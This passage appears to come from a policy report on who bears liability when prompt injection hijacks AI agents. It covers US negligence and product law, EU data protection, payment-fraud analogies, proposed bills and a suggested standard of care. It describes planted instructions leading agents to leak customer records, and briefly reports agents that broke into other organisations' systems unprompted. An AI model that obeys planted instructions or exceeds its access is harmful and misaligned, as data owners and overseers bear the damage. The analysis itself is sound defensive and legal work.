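The Forum's list of responsible parties leaves out the people whose records an agent reads. They have no role in securing the agent, and unless they can take legal action against the shop or the vendor, they bear any loss that nobody refunds.

### Negligence claims in the United States

The shop's customers never agreed to the vendor's cap, so it does not bind them. They can sue the shop, the vendor or both. To win a negligence case, they must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused them a kind of harm the law compensates.

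A duty of care is easier to establish against the shop than against the vendor, because the shop chose to collect the records. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that an employer that collected its employees' personal data had to take reasonable care to protect it from thieves. The vendor in the example never dealt with the shop's customers and may not have known they existed.

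Software makers can nevertheless face such claims. In 2023 criminals used an SQL injection flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program from Progress Software, to steal the data of tens of millions of people. Most of the victims had never heard of Progress, but their banks, employers or pension funds had used its software. In 2025 a federal judge in Massachusetts let negligence claims against the company go ahead. The judge did not decide whether Progress was liable, but plaintiffs could make a similar argument against a model vendor.

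It would be harder to prove that a model vendor had been careless. One successful attack proves little, because no model resists every prompt injection. SQL injection, by contrast, has a dependable fix, so a court can ask why a company did not use it. The victims would do better to compare the vendor's model with its competitors' models. A court might well find the model unreasonably weak if attacks succeeded against it in half the test cases and against rival models in fewer than a tenth, provided the tests resembled how the shop used the model.

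The vendor would reply that it had warned customers about prompt injection and told them to restrict their agents. Such warnings help the vendor and hurt the shop, because the shop connected strangers' emails to its customer records after being told of the danger. The shop also could not simply blame the thief, because a crime does not normally excuse a careless defendant if reasonable care should have guarded against that kind of crime.

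The economic loss rule is a further obstacle. It bars negligence claims for financial losses that don't arise from physical injury or property damage. States apply it differently. In *Dittman*, where thieves had used the stolen data to file false tax returns, the court held that the rule did not bar the employees' claim. In the same year, a federal appeals court applying Illinois and Missouri law refused to let banks recover the cost of replacing their customers' cards and refunding fraudulent charges after thieves stole card data from the grocery chain Schnuck Markets.

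The rule is usually even stricter for the shop's own claim against the vendor, because courts expect two businesses to settle financial risks in their contract. The $60,000 cap therefore usually limits what the shop can recover.

### Whether a model is a product

Under strict liability for defective products, the victims would not have to prove carelessness, though in American law they would often still have to show that a safer design was feasible. Strict liability was developed for physical goods, and courts disagree about whether software counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida treated the app as a product for claims about its design. She also let a claim proceed against Google as the alleged maker of a component. That part of the ruling could matter to model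 vendors, since a model is a component of the shop's agent. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the decision.

Even if other judges follow this ruling, it may not help people whose data leaked. Product liability generally requires an injury to a person or damage to property other than the product, and a stolen address or salary figure is neither. A prompt injection that made an agent unlock a door or disable a medical device would fit product liability much better.

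### Proving that a leak did harm

The shop's customers must also show that the leak injured them. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals. The US Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 people whose misleading reports had been sent to other businesses could sue for damages in federal court. The false alerts about the other 6,332 had stayed in the agency's files, and the risk of future harm alone was not enough.

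The customers' position is stronger in the example because a thief already has the records. Federal appeals courts have often accepted a claim when thieves took data deliberately and had misused some of it or offered it for sale. They have been more doubtful when nothing had happened after the theft. An injection victim may have trouble showing even that the data was stolen, because the agent's email could look like ordinary business. A customer who suffers fraud a year later may also have trouble tracing it to this theft, since the same details may have been lost in several other breaches.

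California avoids part of this problem by setting damages in advance. If certain sensitive data leaks because a business failed to maintain reasonable security, each affected resident can claim roughly $100 to $800 without proving a financial loss. For 20,000 Californians, that would total $2 million to $16 million. The claim is against the shop, as the business responsible for the data. This gives deployers a strong reason to restrict their agents but does little to make vendors train better models.

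### The federal hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, usually if the losses reach $5,000. The thief acted intentionally, though a defence lawyer might dispute whether planting text for someone else's agent to read counts as access. The vendor did not intend any unauthorised access, and the Act also bars suits over negligently designed software, so victims cannot use it to sue a vendor merely because its model was vulnerable to prompt injection.

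### Claims under European data protection law

If the shop is in the European Union, its customers have a clearer route to compensation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places the main duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The controller is normally the deployer. A vendor that runs the model for the shop is usually a processor, which handles data on the controller's instructions. A developer that only publishes a model for others to run on their own computers may be neither.

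Under the GDPR, both controllers and processors must provide security appropriate to the risk. People can claim for financial loss and for non-material damage, such as distress. In a 2023 case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency that exposed the data of millions of people, the EU's Court of Justice held that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage. A successful hack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but the controller has to prove that its measures were appropriate. In an American negligence suit, the plaintiff normally has to prove that the measures were inadequate.

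Damages per person can be small. In a 2024 case about data that outsiders had collected from Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that losing control of one's data was damage in itself, and suggested that about €100 might be appropriate. At that rate, the shop would owe its 20,000 customers €2 million.

A processor is liable only if it broke duties that the GDPR places specifically on processors, or acted against the controller's lawful instructions. The customers could argue that a model that follows strangers' instructions is not appropriately secure, or that the vendor acted on a thief's instructions instead of the shop's. The vendor could answer that it processed exactly the text the shop's software sent it. No court appears to have decided the point. If both companies were responsible, a customer could claim the full amount from either, and the company that paid could recover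 the other's share. Their contract can limit what they owe each other but not what the customer may claim.

The GDPR also requires a controller to choose processors that offer sufficient guarantees of security, so in principle a shop could be at fault for choosing a model known to be weak against prompt injection. This could create demand for resistant models if buyers could tell which models are resistant.

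A vendor is more exposed when it sells its own agent to consumers. OpenAI is the data controller for ChatGPT's individual users in Europe, and people who use an agent for household matters are largely exempt from the GDPR. If that agent leaks the user's data or a friend's, no deploying business stands between the victim and the vendor.

### Leaked and destroyed data in the Product Liability Directive

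American courts still disagree about whether software is a product, but the EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats it as one, including AI systems. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. Victims must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but they don't have to prove carelessness. Courts can presume some of this when the technical evidence is too complicated.

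Several of its provisions seem well suited to prompt injection. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. Neither a third party's role in causing the damage, such as a hacker's, nor a cap in a contract reduces the maker's liability to the victim. A maker can usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but this defence would be difficult to use for a weakness that researchers have discussed since 2022.

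Yet the directive doesn't cover the loss in the example. It compensates individuals for death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Its preamble distinguishes destroyed or corrupted data from leaked data and leaves compensation for leaks to data protection law. Under the directive, a family may have a claim against the vendor if a planted instruction makes an agent delete the only copies of the family's photographs, but the family has no claim if the agent only sends them to a stranger.

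There may be a narrow exception for psychological harm, which the directive counts as personal injury if it is medically recognised. Someone who became ill after an agent exposed their therapy records might try to claim for the illness. The shop cannot claim under the directive, because only individuals can. The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law, sets security requirements for digital products but is not a compensation scheme for victims of leaks.

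### Lawsuits so far

Apparently nobody has yet publicly sued or announced a settlement over data stolen through indirect prompt injection. The closest cases concern other problems. In 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes an AI search tool for doctors, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, for allegedly using prompts to extract its chatbot's hidden instructions. The alleged attacker in that case used the chatbot directly, and no customer sought compensation from a vendor.

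In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because its chatbot had given the passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. No attacker was involved. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The passenger had dealt only with the airline and did not need to find out who made the software. A customer of the shop would probably also start by making a claim against the shop.

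The lack of lawsuits might mean that serious losses are still rare, but arbitration and private settlements would also keep many disputes out of public view, and low liability caps make claims against vendors hardly worth bringing. Whatever the reason, vendors have not yet had to plan for a court judgment over prompt injection.

### How much of the loss reaches the vendor

In the example, the vendor would probably pay nothing. The shop would have to show that the vendor had broken a contract in which it promised very little, and even if the shop won completely, it would recover only 2% of the total loss. The shop would bear most of the $3 million, especially if its customers won compensation. In the United States, many customers would recover only part of their losses or none.

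The vendor's share could be much larger if the customers sued it directly and won, because the cap would not apply to them. The vendor might then recover the money from the shop under its indemnity, but a bankrupt shop could not pay. A vendor that sells its own agents in Europe is more likely to bear a large share, because data protection law treats it as the controller, but it still pays only if victims discover the leak and make a claim.

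For models that other companies rent, a reasonable guess is that contracts and law together make the vendor bear between none and a few per cent of injection losses, not counting damage to its reputation. In the earlier worked example, where injections could cost $200 million a year, a vendor that bore 2% of losses would spend $1 million on resistance, leaving $100 million of losses. The best amount to spend would be $13.1 million.

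## Whether shifting losses has improved security before

In theory, a vendor that bears more of the losses from prompt injection will spend more on preventing them. This is untested for AI, but courts, card companies and regulators have changed who pays for payment fraud several times. American states have also made data leaks more expensive for companies by requiring them to tell the people affected.

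### Disputed cash withdrawals

By the early 1990s, an American bank had to refund a cash withdrawal that a customer denied making unless it could prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible without access to its computers. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) reports that banks there became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security, because they spent the money more effectively.

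Anderson's earlier paper *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993) explains how British banks could overlook their own failures. The banks argued that a computer fault would produce disputed withdrawals all over the country, and since most happened near the customer's home, they blamed the customer. But bank employees who stole cards and PINs also tended to use them nearby. Anderson estimated that a bank with 50,000 staff that issued cards through its branches might expect about two such thefts every working day. A bank that rarely had to pay refunds had little reason to investigate them.

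The comparison rests largely on case histories, because banks kept their fraud figures secret. It compares different countries instead of following one through a change in the rules, so other differences between the banking systems could explain part of the result. It also doesn't show whether American thieves turned to other crimes. Still, it adds a second effect of liability to the worked example, in which a larger loss share only makes a vendor spend more. Liability can also make a firm find out where its losses come from, and so spend the same money better.

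### Chip cards in American shops

A thief who copies a card's magnetic stripe can make a working counterfeit. A chip creates a new code for each purchase, so a copy of old data is not enough. Until October 2015, the bank that issued an American card usually bore the loss when someone used a counterfeit in a shop. The four big card networks then moved the loss to whichever party complied least with the chip standard (Orrick, 2015). If the bank had issued a chip card but the shop could read only stripes, the shop paid. A shop could avoid these losses by installing a chip reader.

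Chip cards spread quickly in the United States. The number of Visa chip cards there rose from 160 million in September 2015 to 521 million in June 2019, according to American Banker's *EMV's proving its mettle in counterfeit reduction*. PYMNTS reported that over roughly the same period, the number of merchant locations that accepted them rose from 392,000 to about 3.5 million, or three quarters of storefronts. At merchants that had installed the technology, counterfeit fraud was 80 percent lower in the quarter ending in September 2018 than in the same quarter of 2015, according to Visa's *Chip technology helped reduce counterfeit fraud by 80 percent* (2019).

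The 80% figure is good evidence that chips stop counterfeiting, but they would do that whoever paid for fraud. The liability rule contributed only to the speed of adoption, and it was not the only cause. Visa had begun the American move to chips in 2011, and huge thefts of card data from the retailers Target and Home Depot in 2013 and 2014 had already alarmed banks. There was also no group of similar shops without the new rule to compare against.

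The rule did change who paid. Using data from payment processors, Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018) found that merchants bore a significantly higher share of fraud losses after the shift, and expected that share to fall as more merchants installed chip readers. After merchants complained, the networks relaxed the rule slightly in 2016. Visa temporarily stopped banks from charging merchants for counterfeit fraud of less than $25 and limited how many cases a bank could charge back on one account, according to *Americans have had chip cards for a year*. Visa expected merchants to face 40% fewer of these charges. The networks also moved the deadline for fuel stations, where refitting the pumps was slow and expensive, from 2017 to 2020.

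Some fraud moved to payments the chip could not protect. Federal Reserve figures show that between 2015 and 2016, fraud on remote card payments, such as online purchases, rose by more than fraud on in-person payments fell. Online shopping was growing anyway, so not all of the increase came from thieves changing their methods. In Britain, which adopted chips about a decade earlier, remote fraud accounted for £423.5 million of the £594.9 million lost to card fraud in 2025, according to Business Quarter's *UK card fraud losses rise to £594.9m* (2026).

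### Compulsory refunds for British scam victims

In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a criminal tricks someone into sending money from their own account, for example by posing as a builder or an investment firm. These scams resemble prompt injection more than counterfeiting does, because the bank carries out an order from a genuine customer who has already been deceived.

From 2019, many British banks followed a voluntary code on refunding scam victims. In 2023, members of the code refunded 68% of their customers' losses, while other firms refunded 17%. The bank that held the criminal's account generally paid nothing. Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund eligible victims up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) lowered the limit from a planned £415,000 after some in the banking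 industry objected, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. The sending firm may deduct up to £100, or refuse a refund if the customer was grossly negligent, but it can do neither if the customer's vulnerability contributed to the loss. The rule doesn't cover international payments or payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. In 2026, Seers reported for Reuters that the UK was the only country with such a rule.

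Victims are better off. In the 18 months to March 2026, firms refunded 88% of the money lost in eligible claims, or £316 million, according to the PSR (2026). They rejected 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, and the regulator saw no sign that customers were becoming much less careful. But only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the rule, so few could have relied on the refunds.

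It is harder to tell whether the rule reduced fraud. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, estimates that losses in the rule's first year were 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of about £73 million a year. The estimate counts scams by the date they happened and includes only those that victims reported within six months, so that early and late scams are comparable.

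The best evidence that the rule contributed comes from differences between firms. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their total payments had the most to lose from the rule, and they cut that rate by 52% to 94%. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by 23% at most. Part of this pattern would probably have appeared anyway, because unusually bad results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. But staff also told the evaluators that the rule had affected their decisions. One said that the industry was more responsive "because we have to pay people out". A bank that already refunded its own customers said that, without the rule, it would not have made major changes at that time to catch accounts used to collect stolen money.

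Other policies changed around the same time. The regulator extended a service that checks whether the recipient's name matches the account, and by 2024 the service covered about 99% of payments on the main system. A law that took effect in late October 2024 gave banks more time to hold suspicious payments. Because the refund rule applied to every firm at once, Frontier Economics could not statistically separate the rule's effect from the effects of these other changes.

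The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, puts APP losses 19% higher in 2025 than in 2024. It counts claims when banks close them, so its 2025 figure includes scams from before the rule, and it also covers businesses and international payments. UK Finance fairly objects that Frontier's method misses investment and romance scams, which victims may take months or years to notice. But delayed claims do not easily explain the latest figures. According to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), APP cases were 25% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and about 69% of them were purchase scams, which victims usually notice fairly soon. The rule may have reduced losses in its first year without stopping a later rise in small scams.

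Some scams also moved outside the rule. Losses to international APP scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several stable years. Scams involving payments to cryptocurrency exchanges grew even more, though that rise had started before the rule. Frontier estimates that preventing fraud and handling claims costs payment firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If the rule caused the whole rise in international scams, the net result is between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain, even after adding an estimate for scams not yet reported. Frontier still thinks the rule was probably worthwhile, since fraud might have grown without it. The regulator planned to start formally consulting on the rules in December 2026.

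### Telling people about a breach

Publicity could make a firm more careful without making it pay victims directly. From October 2023, Britain's regulator published figures on how the 14 largest banking groups handled APP fraud. Banks used them to compare themselves with competitors, but Frontier found little sign that the figures changed what banks did, and no clear evidence that customers left the worst performers.

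In 2003, California became the first American state to require companies to tell people when their personal data had been lost or stolen. Other states followed at different times. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 to compare changes in identity theft in states that had adopted a law with changes in states that had not. They found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. At most 35% of known identity thefts came from breaches, so this would reduce total identity theft by only about 2%.

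HP Labs' *Data Breach Disclosure Laws Are Not so Effective in Reducing Identity Theft* (2008) reported that an early version of the study had found no statistically significant effect. The later estimate used more years of data, but an effect this small is easy to get wrong. Many victims never complain to the Commission, and a warning letter may prompt more of them to do so, which would hide some of the benefit. Large companies also operate in many states, so one state's law can improve security in others, which makes the law look weaker than it is. If thieves instead turned to people in states without a law, the law would look stronger than it is.

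Even a real fall in identity theft need not mean better security, since people who receive a warning may prevent thefts themselves by closing an account or checking their credit record. During the same years, Americans also gained the right to free annual credit reports, which made fraud easier to spot everywhere.

*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) still describes the effectiveness of these laws as "far from settled". In theory, they work mainly by making companies fear for their reputation and sales, and to a lesser extent by exposing them to lawsuits. Kesari, in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, argues that studies should not treat the laws as alike. Some require companies to tell a regulator as well as the victims, some let victims sue, and they differ in how likely harm must be before a company has to send a notice. Kesari compares each state that adopted a law with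 a weighted mix of other states, and examines which provisions make a difference.

### How prompt injection compares

| Case | Are losses counted in money? | Was there a known fix? | Which firms stood between the cause and the victim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed withdrawals | Yes | Mostly, through tighter controls inside the bank | Usually one bank |
| Counterfeit cards | Yes | Yes, the chip | The card's issuer and the shop, under common network rules |
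| APP scams | Yes | No, only partial defences | Two payment firms, often with an online platform or phone network before them |
| Breach notices | Only partly | Depends on the breach | Often several |
| Prompt injection | Only if the agent spends or transfers money | Not for the model, but for some weaknesses around it | A model vendor, a deployer and sometimes makers of outside tools |

After a scam empties an account, the customer and the bank both know how much money is gone, but when an agent sends a private file to a stranger, there may be no missing money and no sign of a theft. Delayed reports alone made British experts disagree about whether scams were rising or falling, and many data leaks may never be reported. A refund rule could, however, cover purchases and transfers by a hijacked agent in much the same way as it covers scams, because those losses appear on a statement.

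The success of chip cards is a poor guide to how liability would affect model training, because no known fix stops a model from ever following a planted instruction. It is more relevant to cheap, known remedies outside the model, such as closing a route by which data can leave. For training, the British scam rule is a closer comparison, because banks had no complete fix either and used warnings, monitoring and delays, which resemble AI developers' partial defences. The largest reductions came from firms that had been far behind the others. Before the rule, the worst firms received 25 to 40 times as much scam money, relative to their payments, as the best. The gap between AI models in PromptArmor's benchmark was similarly wide, so liability might also do most to improve the weakest models.

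The number of firms involved matters most when a company rents a model and builds its own agent. Card networks could write one rule for banks and shops, and could check who had installed a chip reader. No comparable body sets rules for model vendors and deployers, and it is harder to check whether a model was resistant enough to prompt injection. Britain avoided arguments about fault by splitting the cost of refunds equally between the payment firms. But 58% of APP cases in the first half of 2026 began on online platforms, which pay nothing under the refund rule. Model vendors would be in a similar position if only deployers had to pay for injection losses. This difficulty mostly disappears when a vendor sells its own agent, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Atlas.

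A firm that becomes liable may also try to pass the blame to its customers. Anderson argues in *Liability and Computer Security* that many security systems are at least as much about shedding liability as about reducing risk. An AI vendor could do this by adding confirmation requests and then holding users responsible for whatever they approve. The British scam rule limits this by letting banks refuse a refund for carelessness only if the customer was grossly negligent. Even so, one firm refused more than a quarter of its claims on that ground, while others refused none.

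## How liability could be placed on developers

British banks know in advance what they owe scam victims, but no law sets out what a model vendor owes when an agent leaks private data. Lawmakers could make vendors liable for losses caused by carelessness, or for all losses regardless of care. They could also define a standard of care and shield vendors that meet it from liability, or stop vendors from using contracts to avoid paying. American politicians have proposed all of these, but mostly in response to other harms, such as chatbots that hurt teenagers and agents that broke into computers with no attacker involved. As a result, the proposals cover prompt injection only in part, and sometimes unintentionally.

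### Negligence and the Hand formula

Under a negligence rule, courts have to decide how much care is enough. American judges often begin with *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke away from a New York pier and sank while its attendant was absent. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner should have kept someone on board if the burden of doing so, B, was smaller than the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L:

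B < P × L

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so it is useful to compare a precaution's cost with the expected loss it prevents. Suppose thieves commit ten serious thefts a year through agents that use one vendor's model, and each theft costs everyone affected a total of $3 million, as in the online shop's case. A court could consider the precautions one at a time. The figures in this table are invented, and the last three rows start from the four thefts a year that remain after one round of retraining.

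| Precaution | Yearly cost | Thefts prevented | Loss prevented | Does reasonable care require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round of adaptive attacks and retraining | $4 million | 6 | $18 million | Yes |
| A second round | $4 million | 1 | $3 million | No |
| User approval for all 500 million emails that agents send | $25 million | 2 | $6 million | No |
| User approval for the 10 million that carry private data to a new address | $0.5 million | 1.5 | $4.5 million | Yes |

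A court should count the time users spend on approvals, valued at five cents a click, even though the vendor doesn't bear this cost. It should also count losses to strangers, which the vendor would otherwise ignore. In the earlier worked example, a vendor that bore 5% of losses spent only $2.2 million a year. Under the Hand formula, that vendor is negligent until its spending reaches $13.1 million.

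Courts rarely have such exact numbers, and judges usually tell juries only that care must be reasonable. But the formula shows which evidence matters, and a vendor can't defend itself just by pointing out that its competitors are no better. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held a tug company liable for cargo lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though few tug owners supplied them. He reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

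A negligence rule can work even if many victims never recover anything. A vendor that takes proper care owes nothing for the thefts that still occur, while a careless vendor is liable for all of them. Suppose that victims of a careless vendor recover a fraction q of their losses. In the worked example, the vendor that decides to be careless will choose its spending, n, to minimise

qL/(1+n) + n

Under a negligence rule, the lowest total cost a vendor can reach with less than proper care is 2√(qL) − 1, where q is the share of losses that victims recover. Proper care costs √L − 1, which is less whenever q is above one quarter, whatever the size of L. If victims recovered 30% of their losses, the vendor would still spend the full $13.1 million on care, compared with only $6.7 million under strict liability, where it pays for thefts however careful it has been. If victims recovered just 10%,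 it would spend $3.5 million under either rule. The true share could easily be that low, since many victims of prompt injection never learn that a theft took place.

### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would apply product liability to AI systems nationwide. People could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. Much of this is ordinary product law. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* traces the bill partly to a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts bills for states.

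Careless design is the most natural claim for a victim of prompt injection. The bill counts training, testing and fine-tuning as part of design, along with any "unexpected skills or behaviors" that result, so a vendor could not argue that it never designed its model to follow injected instructions. The victim would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. A competitor's more resistant model would be good evidence that such a design existed. The victim would not have to show this if the design was "manifestly unreasonable", but the bill doesn't define that phrase.

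A failure-to-warn claim would usually be weaker, because vendors already tell customers about prompt injection and the bill excludes obvious risks. Such a claim would be stronger in a case like the Grok leak, because xAI knew about the problem and did not warn users.

The bill does not mention leaked data. It defines harm as damage to property, physical injury, "financial or reputational injury", or serious emotional distress. A customer who loses $500 to fraud after a leak has clearly suffered a financial injury, a kind of loss that the economic loss rule often excludes from negligence cases. A patient whose therapy notes become public could claim for distress or damage to reputation. But someone whose address reached a thief would probably have no claim if nothing further had happened yet. To cover such people, Congress would have to add the unauthorised disclosure of personal data to the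 bill's definition of harm, and federal courts might still require a more concrete injury.

The online shop would have trouble using the bill to recover its own $2 million. The section on who may sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals, although one heading refers to harm to a "business or consumer". The shop's customers could sue within four years of when they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause, which helps victims whose data surfaces long after the theft.

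The bill puts little liability on deployers, treating them as developers only if they substantially modify an AI system or intentionally misuse it. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes this as an attempt to divide responsibility among the many companies behind an AI product. This rule does not cover the most common mistake involving prompt injection, which is giving an agent more access than it needs. A company that did so would have neither modified nor misused the model if the developer expected customers to connect it to their files.

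The definition of a developer partly fills this gap. It includes anyone who designs or codes an AI system, even for their own business, and an agent is an AI system. Microsoft would therefore count as the developer of Copilot, and OpenAI as the developer of the model inside it. The shop might also count, because it built its own agent. A company that bought a finished agent and carelessly gave it access to every employee's mailbox would not count as a developer, though victims could still sue the company under state law.

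### Strict liability and the CLAIM Act

On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to her news release (Targeted News Service). Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

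If such a law covered prompt injection, the shop's customers could sue the vendor without arguing over whether it had trained its model well enough. They would still have to show that the agent caused their loss. The vendor would reply that the thief caused it, or that the shop did by giving the agent too much access. A final version of the law could prevent this dispute by stating that an attacker's instructions do not excuse the developer and that a leak of personal data counts as harm.

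The AI LEAD Act would also impose a form of strict liability on developers for products in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. The developer would be liable even if it had taken "all possible care" and had no contract with the victim. But the victim would first have to prove that the product was defective, and one successful attack doesn't necessarily make a model defective.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, made the case for strict liability in his 2024 paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. In a negligence case, he argues, the victim has to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken, and there may be none if nobody yet knows how to make the system safe. Courts are also unlikely to ask whether the developer should have done more safety research or not released the system at all. Under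 strict liability, the developer pays for the harm even if the victim can't identify a missed precaution, so it has a reason to consider every way of reducing the risk, including those a court wouldn't consider.

This reasoning applies well to prompt injection, where better training methods may do more good than any precaution available now. The choice between negligence and strict liability also affects how widely people use agents, because even the best level of spending on precautions leaves some losses. Under negligence, victims bear those losses, so agents seem cheaper than they are. Under strict liability, the vendor adds the losses to its prices, and customers who gain little from an agent stop using it.

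Weil also proposes punitive damages for cases that came close to a catastrophe, because no company could pay for the catastrophe itself. Most injection losses are far too small for that argument. The problem with them is that many are never discovered. If victims discovered one theft in five, a court would have to award five times the loss in each proven case to give the vendor the right incentive. Judges seldom calculate damages this way, and the few victims who sued would receive a windfall.

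Other proposals for strict liability would not cover an ordinary leak. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, covers only catastrophic harm. Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm recommended to the Senate strict liability for serious injuries and deaths, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. But the Future of Life Institute (2026) also argues for its bill on the grounds that victims cannot prove negligence when only the developer has the evidence about design and training. That argument fits prompt injection closely, because only the vendor knows which attacks it tried before release and which weaknesses it decided to accept.

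### Whether the Hawley–Murphy bill covers injection

In autumn 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems, Hawley and Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that the main American hacking law requires proof of intent, and that no one at OpenAI had told the agents to attack anybody. According to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, the act would amend that law to make developers civilly and criminally liable if they lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack.

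The bill would apply to few prompt injection cases. A thief who plants instructions has the criminal intent that was missing at OpenAI, so the difficulty is finding the thief rather than redefining the crime. The hijacked agent also usually doesn't hack anything. In EchoLeak, Copilot had permission to read the employee's email and files. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer took money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use. The Supreme Court held that he had not broken the hacking law, because he was entitled to see that information. An agent that sends out a file it was allowed to open is in much the same position.

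The bill could apply if a planted instruction made an agent break into another company's computers. The developer would then have to justify its safeguards against hacking, and resistance to planted instructions could reasonably count as one of them. That might improve the security of coding agents, which have the skills to break into systems, but it would do little to stop an assistant from leaking its user's email.

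### The debate over software liability

Lawmakers have considered making software companies liable for poor security for more than two decades. In 2002 a panel of the US National Research Council suggested that Congress consider increasing software vendors' liability for breaches. In 2007 a House of Lords committee recommended that Britain move towards vendor liability in the long run. Opponents answered that all complex software has flaws, that customers often configure it badly, and that volunteers who write free software could not bear the risk. People now make all of these arguments about AI.

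Later proposals were narrower. In 2020, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, created by Congress, recommended that companies that assemble finished products should be liable for attacks through flaws they knew about and had not patched. The Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 called for a law that would stop powerful software companies from disclaiming all liability and set higher standards for high-risk uses. The law would also include a safe harbour, which is legal protection for companies that can show they followed specified practices for developing and maintaining their products securely. The strategy placed responsibility on companies that sell finished products, not on the open-source developers whose code those companies use.

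The White House consulted legal scholars on what the standard should be, but Congress had not passed such a law when the Biden administration left office in January 2025, and it still hasn't. In June 2025, President Trump dropped a plan to require federal software suppliers to submit evidence of secure development.

Some states have created their own safe harbours. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies that follow a recognised security framework a defence against negligence claims over data breaches. According to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*, several state proposals on AI would similarly protect companies that follow the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. This framework asks organisations to identify, measure and manage their risks. A vendor could do all of that and still sell a model that fails half of its injection tests.

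The lawyer Jim Dempsey suggested a way around this problem in 2024. A company would be liable for well-known, avoidable flaws in its product however good its procedures were, but good procedures would protect it from liability for flaws that are hard to find. Prompt injection flaws fall fairly neatly into these two categories. An agent that loads images from any server on the internet has a well-known flaw that its developer can remove. Nobody can completely remove a model's weakness to unfamiliar attacks, so it makes more sense to ask how seriously the vendor looked for it.

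### A standard of care for prompt injection

A standard for injection could have four requirements:

1. Before releasing a model or agent, and every six months afterwards, the company has an outside team attack it in the kinds of work customers use it for. The team adapts its attacks to the defences and gets at least 100 attempts at each scenario.
2. The company publishes the share of attempts and the share of scenarios in which attacks succeeded, with and without added safeguards.
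3. An agent starts with the fewest permissions its job requires. Unless the customer decides otherwise, it cannot load images from unknown servers, and it asks before sending private data to a new address.
4. When someone demonstrates a way to steal data, the company closes it or switches off the affected feature within 30 days. If it can do neither, it warns customers.

A vendor that rents out a model would have to meet the testing and publication requirements, and whoever builds the agent would set its permissions. The deadline would apply to whichever company controls the faulty part, as Microsoft did in EchoLeak.

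The number of attempts matters because attackers who keep trying succeed far more often than a single attempt would suggest. The standard sets no maximum attack success rate because any fixed limit would soon be out of date, and vendors would train their models to pass that particular test. A court could instead compare a vendor's published rates with those of similar products released around the same time.

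Companies that honestly publish their test results take a legal risk, because victims could use a bad result against them. American evidence law already encourages companies to fix flaws, since a plaintiff generally cannot use a later fix to prove earlier negligence. But it does not give the same protection to test results from before the theft. Without a safe harbour, a company's lawyers might advise it to test less, or at least to record less about its tests.

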